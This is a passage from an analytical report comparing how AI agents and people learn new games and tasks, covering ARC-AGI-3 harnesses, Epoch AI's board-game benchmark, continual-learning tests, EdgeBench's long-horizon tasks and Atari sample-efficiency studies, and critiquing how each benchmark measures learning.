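| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW pointed out that Astra did far better with no reasoning effort and the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort and the Standard harness, so memory mattered more than effort. Preserved reasoning doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because the score in the first row rose by more than 60 points with effort set to "none", when there should have been little private reasoning to preserve. Better handling of long histories may account for much of that rise.

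Oddly, the Standard score is higher with no effort than with low effort. This may be because a model that can't reason in private writes more of its thinking in its reply, which the Standard harness keeps. At low effort, the model may do that thinking in private and then lose it. This is a guess, but anyone with the full records could test it by comparing the lengths of the notes.

TNW also quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who criticise companies for "benchmaxxing", or re-running tests under different conditions until the score improves. OpenAI advertised its highest score, but ARC Prize published all twelve, and the lowest Provider Adapter score was 96.7%. Picking the best effort setting therefore made little difference to the score, while the choice of harness changed it a great deal.

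The Standard harness score is better for ranking models from different companies. ARC Prize adds that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with that harness. But the Provider Adapter score seems fairer for comparing models with people, who also remember their own reasoning. Nobody has measured how people would do if they forgot their reasoning after every key press and had to rely on notes.

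Even Astra's Standard score of 62.7% is above OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average tester, and Astra's games were harder than the ones used for that estimate. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 had both scored below 48%.

### Harnesses that contain the answer

The foundation originally worried that people would build their own understanding of the games into the software. At the extreme, a harness can simply replay a person's moves. ARC Prize's *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard* reports that a harness the organisation built with as much human knowledge as possible scored 95.3% on the public games. On the same May 2026 list, a general-purpose harness with memory and the ability to run code scored 5.2%.

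The Duke University harness was somewhere in between. It let Claude Opus 4.6 write Python programs to search the record of its moves, so the model didn't have to keep hundreds of frames in its context. The team had three public games to work with, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and the model solved all of them in about as many moves as people took. The foundation then tried the harness on the rest of the public set. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a version of tr87 and 0% on bp35. Without the harness, it had scored 0% on both.

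The foundation concluded that success with such a harness on familiar games doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones, and The Decoder described tr87 as a known game and bp35 as an unknown one. But tr87 isn't among the three games the team had worked with. Unless the team had some other access to it, both games were new, and the harness helped with tr87 but not with bp35. People also found bp35 much harder, with only one in seven players finishing it, compared with half for tr87. The example therefore shows that the harness was unreliable on new games, but is weaker evidence that it had been fitted to particular ones.

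By September, general-purpose software was enough to complete the public games. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, from Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, reports that Claude Opus 5 finished every level of the 25 public games. Its harness let it search a log of the game and run code, and it wrote 734 small programs. Strands Agents contrasts this result with the model's official score of 30.16%, but this again compares easier public games with harder hidden ones. Recordings of people solving the public games have also been online since April. The result is the company's own claim, and it would be stronger evidence if it came from the semi-private set.

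### How Astra worked out the rules

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May 2026, examines how these two earlier models failed. The foundation reviewed 160 recordings of the models with the help of coding agents, and people checked the findings by hand. Three mistakes were common.

The most common failure was to identify what a key did without working out why it mattered. In a game called cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to copy a pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 had identified the key that turned the container by its fourth move, and had seen another key dip it by its sixth. It never combined the two actions, and scored zero.

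Another mistake was confusing a new game with a familiar one. GPT-5.5 treated ls20 as the arcade game Breakout and tested ideas that made sense only in Breakout. People also compare new games to ones they know, but GPT-5.5 based its moves on the comparison.

The third mistake was to learn the wrong lesson from a success. Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 moves using the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required the real rule, which involved pushing objects and matching shapes, but the model kept to its theory and got no further.

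Astra wrote down its theories much more exactly. In the notes it chose to carry forward, it invented a shorthand for each game, which ARC Prize compares to algebra. One note from the game wa30 records in about half a line the turn number, the player's coordinates, the direction the player faces, and that the player is carrying nothing. In s5i5, where the player lengthens and shortens coloured mechanisms, Astra listed its planned changes in order, with the coordinates of the button for each.

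Notes like these amount to a small model of the game, which the agent can use to predict the result of a move before making it. They are also short. With the Standard harness, a model's notes are its only memory of its earlier reasoning, so precision matters more than length. ARC Prize had seen other models write in a similar way, but found Astra's notes more precise and denser. It hasn't published a measurement of this, and it chose the examples itself.

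ARC Prize also tried Astra in a research harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. In tu93, a maze with guards, Astra began with a program for finding routes. When it discovered it could fight, it added a second program for combat, and later a third to predict where patrols would go. A fourth program compared its predictions with what happened in the game.

The last program is the most revealing, because a player who checks predictions against the screen will notice when a theory is wrong, which Claude Opus 4.7 failed to do in ka59. Notes and programs don't reveal what happens inside the model, but they do affect its play, because later moves depend on them. The human testers had no programming tools or even a scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG runs as the joint work of a model and its tools and doesn't compare them with people.

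### The prediction that failed

After the preview in the summer of 2025, ARC Prize wrote that action efficiency showed "a clear divide between human-level and AI-level performance". The results at the time supported this. The winner of the preview competition, a program called StochasticGoose, explored the games using a small neural network trained to predict which actions would change the picture. It completed 18 levels in 255,964 actions, or more than 14,000 per completed level. Most people who finished a preview game needed at most a few hundred actions for the whole game.

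The foundation expected the gap to last even after agents could finish the games. But with the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This run scored 98.6%, while OpenAI advertised a different run that scored slightly higher.

ARC Prize now finds that the best models either fail to grasp a game or play it efficiently, with little in between. A likely reason is that most of a player's moves come after the rules are clear, when the player has to plan a route and follow it without slips, which computers are good at. Liu and colleagues' recordings of players thinking aloud are consistent with this. Once agents knew a level's rules, they needed about half as many moves as people to finish it.

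The scoring rules may exaggerate the pattern. The foundation stops an agent at five times the baseline, so an agent that would have solved a level with six times as many moves as a person counts as having failed. But the limit doesn't explain why there were so few successes at two, three or four times the baseline, so the prediction still looks wrong.

### What a near-perfect score shows

Astra's result is strong evidence that an agent can work out new rules from its own experiments, using fewer of them than most people do. Its lead looks somewhat larger than it should, for two reasons. People earned a bonus for solving games but nothing for saving moves. Models also received each frame as text, from which they could read exact positions, while people had to judge them by eye. A group of people with a reason to save moves would be a better comparison. That might narrow the gap, but Astra's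 average saving of more than half is large enough that some lead would probably remain.

There is more doubt about how new the games were. The foundation wants its official scores to reflect systems that nobody has specially prepared for ARC-AGI-3, and its paper lists training on large numbers of generated lookalike games as one form of preparation. But the foundation cannot inspect a company's training data. Claude Opus 5's results give some reason for concern. According to The Decoder, the model scored 43.4 on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, which was a statistical tie with Kimi K3 and Anthropic's earlier Fable 5. On ARC-AGI-3, however, it was far ahead of Fable 5, so part of its improvement there may be specific to that benchmark's format.

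That comparison is about Claude Opus 5, and Astra may be different. As with the older ARC puzzles, changing the format would be a direct check. For example, the games could be played on a network of linked points instead of a grid, to see whether Astra's lead over first-time human players shrank.

The games are also deterministic, which makes them unusually easy to learn from in one respect. The same move in the same situation always has the same result, so a player who presses a key once and sees a block turn has learned what the key does there. Outside games, results vary. If a new sales approach works 70% of the time and the usual one works 50% of the time, it takes about 50 attempts to be reasonably confident that the new one is better. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether an agent that learns from a single clear result is also good at learning from fifty unclear ones.

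Success is just as clear, even though players have to guess the goal, which most tests don't require. A level ends as soon as the player wins, so even an agent that misunderstood the goal learns that it has reached it. By contrast, a new employee who misunderstands the purpose of a report may go on writing it wrongly for months.

The fully private games are also used in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*, which offers $700,000 to the first eligible entry that scores 100%. Entries must be open source and run without internet access, which excludes Astra because it runs on OpenAI's servers. The winners of the first interim prizes, for work up to 30 June 2026, all used small, freely available models. The best entry, by the company Tufa Labs, ran a version of Alibaba's Qwen model and let it write its own code during play. The team found that the model played worse with tools they had built by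 hand. If nobody wins the main prize this year, it stays open for the next competition.

Since the Astra result, ARC Prize has been considering what its next test should measure. It has mentioned open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself or its successors. Neither ends in a clear win, as a game does, so the foundation will need a different way to decide when an agent has succeeded.

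## Whether agents improve with long practice

Most people are much better at a job after three months than on their first day. ARC-AGI-3 is a poor measure of this kind of improvement, because its games are short and the score depends on a first attempt. In 2026 several groups tested for such improvement by giving agents the same long task repeatedly, or leaving them to work on one task for many hours.

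### What an agent can carry forward

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test built on professional work, describes learning as an update to two things: the model's weights, θ, and everything the harness stores for later use, s. After the agent's nth batch of experience, e,

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

where U is whatever procedure turns experience into changes. A commercial agent's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so it can learn only by changing s. For a bookkeeping agent, s might include a record of past invoices, a note that one supplier tends to bill twice, and a small program for converting currencies.

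The simplest form of memory is a complete record of what the agent did and saw, kept in the model's input. Nothing is lost until the input is full, but the model has to process the record again at every step and may not give each part the right weight. In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) found that agents with a complete record relied too heavily on their latest tasks and neglected older ones that were still relevant.

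Notes take up less room, but the agent has to decide what to write down before it knows what will matter, and it may write down something false. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which players combine ingredients to make gems. After one combination failed, an agent added a rule to its instructions forbidding many others, including one that would have worked. A rule like this is hard to correct because it stops the agent from collecting evidence that the rule is wrong.

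Files can hold far more than the agent's input, but they help only if the agent opens the right one when it needs it. Some memory systems search automatically. Mem0, for example, extracts facts as the agent works and retrieves the most relevant ones at each step. Such a system can miss a fact whose relevance isn't obvious, or retrieve one that is out of date.

Compaction loses any detail that is in neither the summary nor the notes, but it can still be better than keeping everything. On its board game test, Epoch AI compared compaction at 250,000 tokens with compaction near each model's input limit. Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 percentage points lower with the earlier compaction, but GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 points higher. On ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by combining compaction with preserved reasoning.

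### Thirty playthroughs without improvement

Epoch AI's test, EBR-bench, uses the first five in-game days of Earthborne Rangers, a card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. The agent gets the rulebook, a card database and a map, and has to find out for itself how to score the 21 objectives.

Before each playthrough the player builds a deck of 24 cards. Threats in the game cause "fatigue", which removes cards from the deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. Epoch AI's figures fit a simple formula in which one further card leaves the deck every round:

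rounds per day = 24 / (1 + fatigue per round)

An expert who takes 0.6 fatigue per round gets 15 rounds to pursue objectives, while a player who moves at random takes 3.5 and gets 5.3. When Epoch AI launched the test in July 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both took 2.1 fatigue per round and got 7.7 rounds, about half as many as the expert. Both models often went straight for an objective without first dealing with the creatures and obstacles in the way.

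The agents played 10 or 30 times, and only the last fifth of the playthroughs counted towards the score. Even over 30 playthroughs, the scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed roughly flat. All three scored far below an experienced human player, who achieved 20 of the 21 objectives.

One likely reason is that the agents experimented little. Epoch AI sorted the possible decks into 32 types and estimated that the strongest deck might allow twice the score of the weakest. Although most playthroughs were free for experiments, each model used one type in at least half of them, and one model used the same type in all of them. Newer models didn't experiment more. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many decks as the newer Claude Opus 4.8.

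Epoch AI also gave the agents a strategy guide with all the advice an experienced player could think of. The guide added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, so the agents had trouble using good notes as well as writing them. A later guide, with a specific deck and step-by-step instructions, helped more.

### Thirteen people and one powerful card

The expert's score in July came from one player's recollection of a recent playthrough, so Epoch AI ran a human study from 15 July to 15 August. It recruited 15 people with varying experience of the game through the personal and professional networks of the test's creators. They earned $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, plus a bonus of 25% for reaching 10 objectives or 50% for reaching 15. They had the same information as the agents and played through a text interface on the same game engine. Two dropped out early, and Epoch AI kept the results of the other 13.

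Epoch AI published detailed results on the benchmark's page but later removed them. The page now shows only the average and best human scores as reference lines, and refers readers to a Twitter thread for the rest. Thirteen acquaintances, some of whom already knew the game, are a weak basis for claims about people in general, though a much better one than a single expert's memory.

Performance jumped with the release of Astra in September. Epoch AI reported that, as of that release, frontier models on average performed better than the median participant and occasionally matched the best. Part of the jump came from a single card, which let a player avoid much of the game's fatigue management and careful travel. According to a summary on Epoch AI's page for the researcher Benjamin Ou, Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting this card.

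Epoch AI banned the card on 22 September because it wanted to measure a broader ability to learn, not just whether an agent could find "one weird trick". The decision is reasonable, but finding the trick was an achievement. Earlier models had used the card without taking full advantage of it, and the best human player relied on it too. The ban also makes the comparison with people slightly unfair to newer agents, which can't use a card that the human participants could.

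### Separating practice from a good start

Astra's high scores alone don't show that it learned from practice. Epoch AI checks for this with a learning score, which is an agent's result after ten playthroughs minus its result in a separate run of two.

For people, Epoch AI instead subtracts the participant's best score in the first two playthroughs, because a person can't forget the game and start again. This may exaggerate how much people learn. Suppose a participant could score 7 from the start, but gets only 4 in the first two playthroughs because those don't count and she wants to explore. If she ends on 14, her learning score is 10 (14 − 4), whereas the agents' method would have given 7 (14 − 7).

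Epoch AI thinks the exaggeration is small. In the records it reviewed, nobody treated the early playthroughs as unimportant, and beginners usually do badly at this game even when they try. Participants who already knew the game also had less left to learn, which biases the result in the other direction.

Epoch AI says the method used with the agents isn't possible with people. That is true for one person, but a tester could randomly assign half the participants to two playthroughs and the other half to ten, then compare the groups' scores. With only 13 people, though, differences between individuals could easily hide the effect of practice.

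Around the end of July, the agents' learning scores were either negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one setting, more than the July models gained from the first strategy guide. But Epoch AI calls the improvement in learning through notes modest.

### What an outside audit found

Epoch AI paid Generality Labs, an organisation that audits benchmarks, to review the first version of the test in July. The auditors called it "extremely well constructed" as a game benchmark, but were more critical of it as a measure of learning because they thought it failed to bring out what the agents could do. They also found a bug in the game engine, which Epoch AI fixed in August.

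| What the auditors suggested | How Epoch AI responded |
|---|---|
| Test agents without notes or without compaction | Cut the practice to two playthroughs instead, since agents compact several times in each one |
| Make agents reorganise their notes regularly | Declined, because keeping notes in order is part of the ability it wants to measure |
| Allow many more playthroughs | Tried 18, then stopped because they added little for the cost |
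| Warn agents before compaction and time it to fit the game | Declined, because coping with compaction is also part of the ability |
| Use one method of compaction for every model | Declined, although it found the argument compelling, because customers would use each company's own method |

The auditors had seen agents leave contradictions in their notes and record anecdotes instead of strategy. Epoch AI's test measures what agents do with the memory they come with. Epoch AI accepts that this is probably not the most they can achieve, and that a more elaborate set-up might produce more learning. The test suits someone deciding whether to use an agent as it is, but a low score doesn't show that the underlying model can't learn.

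I'm less convinced by the decision to drop the longer runs. Epoch AI had found that runs of 18 playthroughs were hardly better than runs of 10, but it stopped doing the longer runs as standard before it reported the gains of Claude Opus 5.5. An agent that learns from its first ten playthroughs might well learn from the next eight, and a person can need dozens to master the game.

### From a board game to databases and sales

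Asawa and colleagues apply a similar subtraction to six kinds of task, including software engineering, disease forecasting and poker. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews with confusing labels and units. One column is called "vrf", and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and gets a higher score for using fewer. Halfway through, the tables are renamed and some columns change format, so some of what the agent has learned is no longer true.

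Every system does the tasks twice, once with its memory of earlier ones and once starting fresh each time. Asawa and colleagues then divide the difference by the room for improvement:

gain = (score with memory − score without memory) / (maximum score − score without memory)

An agent that improves from 40 to 55 out of 100 gains 15 of the 60 points it had left, or 25%. One that improves from 80 to 85 gains 5 of the 20 it had left, which is also 25%. Comparing raw point gains would make a model that starts well look like a poor learner, because it has little left to gain. EBR-bench has this problem because it counts objectives without adjusting for the starting score.

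The best result, published in June 2026, was a 25.4% gain by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the input. The same model gained 18.2% with a notepad. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with its full history and 8.6% with ACE, a system that maintains a written playbook and cost more than three times as much to run.

Asawa and colleagues conclude that a plain history beats dedicated memory systems, but in their results GPT-5.4 gained 20.2% with one such system, Mem0, almost the same as with its full history. The sequences are also only tens of tasks long, so most of the history fits in the input. A year of history from a job wouldn't fit, and good notes might then matter much more.

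Memory in the form of notes helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 most when conditions had just changed and it had to reuse older knowledge, while a full history helped it adapt once it had seen the new conditions. Some agents kept relying on early, mistaken assumptions about the database even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

Gains varied widely between tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved at forecasting sales by the third attempt, but gained very little in poker, software engineering or the disease studies. Experts had checked that each task could be learned, but nobody measured how quickly the experts themselves would have learned it. The models tested are now several generations old.

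*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, resembles a series of work assignments. It has 120 tasks with five levels each, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, passed 47.7% of all levels and finished 23.3% of the tasks.

An agent whose performance stayed steady would produce nearly the same figures, so they do not by themselves show that agents get stuck as the work goes on. An agent that passed three quarters of the levels it reached, without getting better or worse, would pass about 46% of all levels and finish about 24% of the tasks. Whether the best system learned anything therefore depends on how much harder the later levels are.

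When agents got feedback on a failed submission and one chance to revise it, the median gain was 5.3 percentage points. This mostly shows that an agent can correct a mistake pointed out to it. To find out whether the agent retained what it learned, testers would need to compare its performance on later levels with and without its memory, as Asawa and colleagues did.

### Twelve hours on one task

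ByteDance published *EdgeBench*, a set of 134 tasks, in July 2026. The tasks include rewriting large programs, analysing scientific data and proving theorems, and an agent works on each for at least 12 hours. The agent can run its own tests any number of times. It can also submit its work to a separate judge, which checks the work against hidden criteria and returns a score or a diagnosis.

For each of five models, the researchers recorded the best score so far at each moment, averaged over the tasks and fitted a curve:

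S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

Here t is the number of hours worked and S_max is the ceiling the score approaches. The score reaches half the ceiling at time t_mid, and a larger β concentrates more of the progress around that time.

The round values S_max = 55, t_mid = 0.8 and β = 1 aren't ByteDance's own, but they come close to the scores of Claude Opus 4.8:

| Hours | Score from the formula | Reported score |
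|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.3 | 39.0 |
| 4 | 45.8 | 45.7 |
| 8 | 50.0 | 49.8 |
| 12 | 51.6 | 51.3 |

With these values the agent gets half of its eventual score in the first 48 minutes. Going from two hours to four adds 6.5 points, but going from 12 hours to 24 would add only 1.7.

The researchers explain the shape by treating each task as a network of parts, in which solving one part makes its neighbours easier to solve. The rate of progress is proportional to x(1 − x), where x is the share already solved, so progress is slow at first, when there is little to build on, and slow again at the end, when little is left to solve. They measure time on a logarithmic scale, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from six to twelve.

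The fit is extremely close, but it isn't strong evidence for this explanation. Three other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well, with typical errors of 0.40 points, compared with 0.39 for this one. The smooth curve also appeared only in the average, while individual tasks had long plateaus and sudden jumps. The formula is more useful for forecasting. It predicted the rest of the 12-hour curves from the first six and a half hours, with typical errors of less than a point.

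### Learning or luck?

A best-so-far score can't fall, and it tends to rise even if the agent learns nothing. Suppose each attempt's score is a random number between 0 and 100. The expected best is 50 after one attempt, 67 after two and 86 after six.

In one EdgeBench task, GPT-5.5 had to reconstruct a famous detection of gravitational waves. It made 224 submissions, of which only 27 raised its best score by at least a tenth of a point. The best-so-far curve rises from 42.8 to 67.0 but doesn't show the failed attempts. This is fine for judging a programmer, who can keep the best version and delete the rest, but not a surgeon, whose failed attempts can harm patients.

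To test whether luck explained the improvement, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks under two conditions. In one, it worked continuously. In the other, it made six separate two-hour attempts, with everything erased in between, and only the best result counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 and the restarts 36.1, so lucky attempts can't explain all of the improvement.

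But the continuous run kept its unfinished work as well as its experience, so the 6.9-point difference includes both advantages. An agent restarted halfway through writing a program, for example, has to write the first half again. A third set of runs, in which each new attempt received the notes from the last one but none of the work, would show how much of the difference came from the lessons alone.

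### Does learning speed double every three months?

EdgeBench claims that agents' learning speed doubles about every three months. A newer model might score higher only because it knew more at the start, so the researchers chose 18 tasks on which the models' first attempts were about equally poor, averaging 6.9 points. They measured how much each model gained in two hours. That gain grew roughly eightfold over the 221 days between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. A larger share of the newer models' submissions were improvements, so the faster gains didn't come only from submitting more often.

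However, models with equal first scores may not have equal knowledge. A statistician and a novice might both fail at first with a data file because neither understands its format. Once they have worked it out, the statistician will improve much faster because she can now use her knowledge. A newer model could gain more in two hours for the same reason, even if it was no better at learning. The measure is also based on hours, so a faster model can fit more experiments into the same time.

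The trend is based on 18 of the 134 tasks and on models spanning less than a year. It can't continue for long on this scale, because an agent that starts at about 7 points out of 100 can gain at most 93. A better test would use new tasks with a higher ceiling and compare models after the same number of submissions as well as the same number of hours.

These results don't show how agents' improvement compares with people's. The researchers recorded how long experts worked on some of the tasks, an average of 57.2 hours, but not how the experts' results improved during that time.

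### People and agents over repeated attempts

Three studies from 2026 track people and agents over repeated attempts. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (April 2026), groups of people and groups of language models played five coordination games in a row. With feedback on which direction to adjust in, the groups of people needed 0.91 fewer rounds with each new game. The groups of language models improved less, by amounts that depended on the model.

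*Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (Guo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) tracked how students' choices changed as they played at least 11 games of a small version of Othello, a four-in-a-row game or a puzzle about trapping a cat. Beginners at Othello tend to flip as many discs as they can, which often leaves them with fewer good moves later. In the positions where the choice of move mattered most, 10 of 11 Othello players improved, as did 11 of 12 four-in-a-row players.

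In tests of four agent designs meant to learn from their own games, the agents sometimes improved for a while and then got worse again. Some wrote down sensible advice, such as checking for threats, but didn't apply it when choosing a move. Others worked out the next position wrongly, for example by misjudging where a piece would land, so they couldn't learn much from what followed.

Li and colleagues' study, from October, gives a more favourable picture of agents and includes much newer models. Its 20 text games have hidden rules that often contradict common sense. In one, a player gets promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch, while hard work achieves nothing. Agents played most of the games five times and the hardest ones ten times, and between 21 and 30 students tried each game. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the last column compares the last few attempts with the first few:

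| Player | Best attempt | Average attempt | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| Five best students in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | +17.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | +27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 with no memory between attempts | 53.4 | 36.6 | −5.1 |

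The last row shows that memory matters. Without it, Claude Opus 5 didn't improve at all.

Li and colleagues correctly emphasise that the best people scored higher than any agent. However, they picked the best of 21 to 30 students separately for each game, whereas each agent's figure is an average over three runs. Picking the best player gives a high score even when nobody is especially good. If 25 equally able players had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of them would typically score about 20 points above the average. All three agents with memory had higher peaks than the five best students, so they probably did better than most of the students.

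It is harder to say who learned faster. The agents improved more between the first and last attempts, but a straight line fitted to all the attempts rises more steeply for the best student (7.3 points per attempt) than for any agent (at most 6.6). Five or ten attempts are also too few to show whether the learning curves would cross later.

The top students also varied their play more between attempts than agents did. After a setback, the students reached a new personal best on their next attempt 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents. Agents more often repeated a strategy that worked fairly well, much as the July models had kept to one deck in Epoch AI's board game. Agents had the advantage in games that required long sequences of steps or exact calculation.

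The harness made a large difference here too. Claude Opus 5's best attempts averaged 74.5 in OpenCode, a general-purpose harness, but no more than 66.1 with any of the research methods for storing experience that Li and colleagues tried. Guo and colleagues' study included two of those methods among its four designs, so it may underestimate what agents can learn with better software.

In half of Li and colleagues' games, the characters or layout change between attempts while the rules stay the same. This is closer to a job, where the same situation rarely comes up twice. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per attempt in unchanging versions of these games, but by 2.2 in the changing ones. Claude Opus 5's improvement fell less, from 4.1 points to 3.5. In a game about winning over a series of bosses, Claude Opus 5 applied a rule it had learned from earlier bosses to new ones, while Claude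 Sonnet 5 tested each new boss's preferences from scratch.

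## Video games made for people, and physical tasks

The games in ARC-AGI-3 and Epoch AI's board game all wait for the player to move, but many commercial video games and real traffic keep going while the player or driver decides what to do. Researchers have compared people with machines on faster and richer games since 2015, and the results depend heavily on each side's prior knowledge.

### How much Atari a machine needs

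In 2015, DeepMind published results for DQN, a program that learned to play old Atari games from the screen image and the score. For each game, it started with random weights and trained on 200 million frames, which is more than 900 hours of play at 60 frames a second. The professional tester who set DeepMind's human score had practised each game for two hours.

Two years later, Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues, in *Human Learning in Atari*, measured how quickly beginners learn. They recruited people online, gave each person an unfamiliar game from a set of four, and explained only which keys to use. Players did better than random play within a minute. In three of the four games, they reached the tester's score within 15 minutes. In all four, they needed only a few minutes to pass the score that an improved version of DQN reached after 115 hours.

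The comparison slightly favours the players. Their learning curves show each person's best score so far, whereas the tester's score is an average over 20 plays. The researchers also picked two of the games because people did better at them than the program ever did. But neither choice could explain a difference as large as that between 115 hours and a few minutes.

### The two-hour test

Atari 100K, a test from 2020, allows a program 100,000 steps in each of 26 games. That is 111 minutes of play, or roughly the practice the tester had. Researchers convert the results to a common scale:

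human-normalised score = (program − random play) / (human − random play)

A score of 0 is no better than pressing keys at random, and 1 matches the tester.

EfficientZero, described in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), was the first program to pass 1 on both the mean (1.90) and the median (1.16). It learns to predict the results of its moves and searches through these predictions before it acts. BBF, the program in *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023), reached a similar level without search. It does eight rounds of training on its stored experience for every step of play, whereas DQN did one round for every four steps. BBF also partly resets its weights at intervals so that it doesn't stay stuck on what it learned first.

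Schwarzer and colleagues call BBF superhuman because the average of the middle half of its scores is 1.045. Yet it beat the tester in only 12 of the 26 games, and EfficientZero in 14. Four of BBF's results show how this can happen:

| Game | Random play | Human tester | BBF | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 370.6 | 12.8 |
| Boxing | 0.1 | 12.1 | 85.8 | 7.1 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307.3 | 6,951.6 | 2,008.3 | 0.26 |
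| Private Eye | 24.9 | 69,571.3 | 40.5 | 0.0002 |

The mean of these four is about 5, although BBF scored far below people on two of them. Newer programs are also uneven across games. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) reports a mean of 156.6% of the human score but a median of 71.3%. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) improves on an enlarged BBF within the same two hours. Its average leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the scores because a few easy games would otherwise inflate it.

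The human standard has not changed since 2015, and *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still uses the original tester's scores. Beginners can reach some of those scores in 15 minutes, so a program that needs two hours to reach them may be several times slower than a person even when it counts as human-level. In Frostbite, which is in both sets of games, beginners reached the tester's score within 15 minutes, while after two hours BBF had a normalised score of 0.54 and EfficientZero 0.05.

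A program that starts from nothing also has to find its first reward by chance. In Freeway, the player scores only by getting all the way across a busy road. A person who sees the road and traffic can guess what to do, but *DyMoDreamer* notes that random play will almost never get across in the time allowed. Four of the six programs it compares scored zero.

### Taking the clues away

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much such guesses help players. They built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, fetches a key and opens a door. They changed how things looked or worked while keeping the layout and the shortest route the same. About 120 people played each version, without being told the goal.

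| What the researchers changed | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 minutes |
| Ladders needed an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes |
| Objects became plain coloured blocks | 4.3 minutes |
| Empty space looked like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes |
| Objects had misleading looks, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 minutes |
| As with empty space above, and no two platforms or ladders looked alike | 7.6 minutes |
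| Decoy blocks hid the real objects | 7.7 minutes |
| All the visual clues about objects disappeared | 20 minutes |

In the last version people died about 40 times, and their movements looked almost random. Many gave up before the end, so 20 minutes probably understates how hard it was for a typical player.

General ideas helped players more than specific facts did. Knowing that keys open doors was useful, but knowing that distinct objects are worth investigating and that similar-looking things behave alike was more useful. Dubey and colleagues note that infants learn these ideas in roughly the order of their importance in the game.

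*Human Learning in Atari* seems to contradict this, because blurring the birds and fish in Frostbite had no significant effect on people's first scores. But the blurred shapes were still visible as separate objects, and knowing about real birds is little use in a game where they push the player's character around. Knowledge of the real world helps when a game is designed to match it, but it can also mislead. When Dubey and colleagues put a princess in a simple game with hidden rewards elsewhere, people went straight to the princess, and a program moving at random earned almost four times as much as they did.

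The researchers compared people with machines on a smaller game because the main one was too hard for learning programs. People finished it with about 3,000 key inputs, or 6,500 when its pictures were made meaningless. A program driven by curiosity needed about 4 million in both versions. Removing the visual clues therefore cut people's advantage from a factor of about 1,300 to about 600. People still knew other things, such as how gravity works and what arrow keys do, so the remaining factor of 600 isn't a pure measure of learning ability either.

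### Giving the knowledge to a machine

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, tried the opposite approach. They built human-like assumptions into a program called EMPA and compared it with 300 people on 90 simple video games. Their measure rewards both progress and speed:

efficiency = (levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / steps taken)

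In the game Bait, the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key. Someone who finishes all five levels in 1,000 steps scores 1 × 5/1,000, or 0.005. The improved DQN took 250,000 steps to finish two of the five levels, scoring 0.4 × 2/250,000, about 1,600 times less. Across the 90 games, the DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67, and more than 10,000 times less efficient in 22.

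EMPA was within a factor of ten of people, above or below, in 79 of the games. It assumes that a game consists of objects with goals and rules for what happens when they touch, and it deliberately brings together kinds of object that haven't yet touched. Good starting knowledge can therefore nearly close a gap of several thousandfold. But EMPA's starting knowledge suits these games better than a person's does. The program receives a list of objects and their positions instead of a picture, and it looks for rules in the same language the designers used to write the games.

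### What a fair comparison would need

Programs that start from nothing are a poor guide to today's agents, which have been trained on millions of documents that mention keys, doors and ladders. Chollet recommended comparing only learners with similar prior knowledge, and Dubey's pairs of games suggest a way to get closer to that. If people and an agent played both the original and the disguised version, the slowdown for each would show how much of their speed came from familiar clues. The disguised version would remove the same clues for both, although each would still have other prior knowledge.

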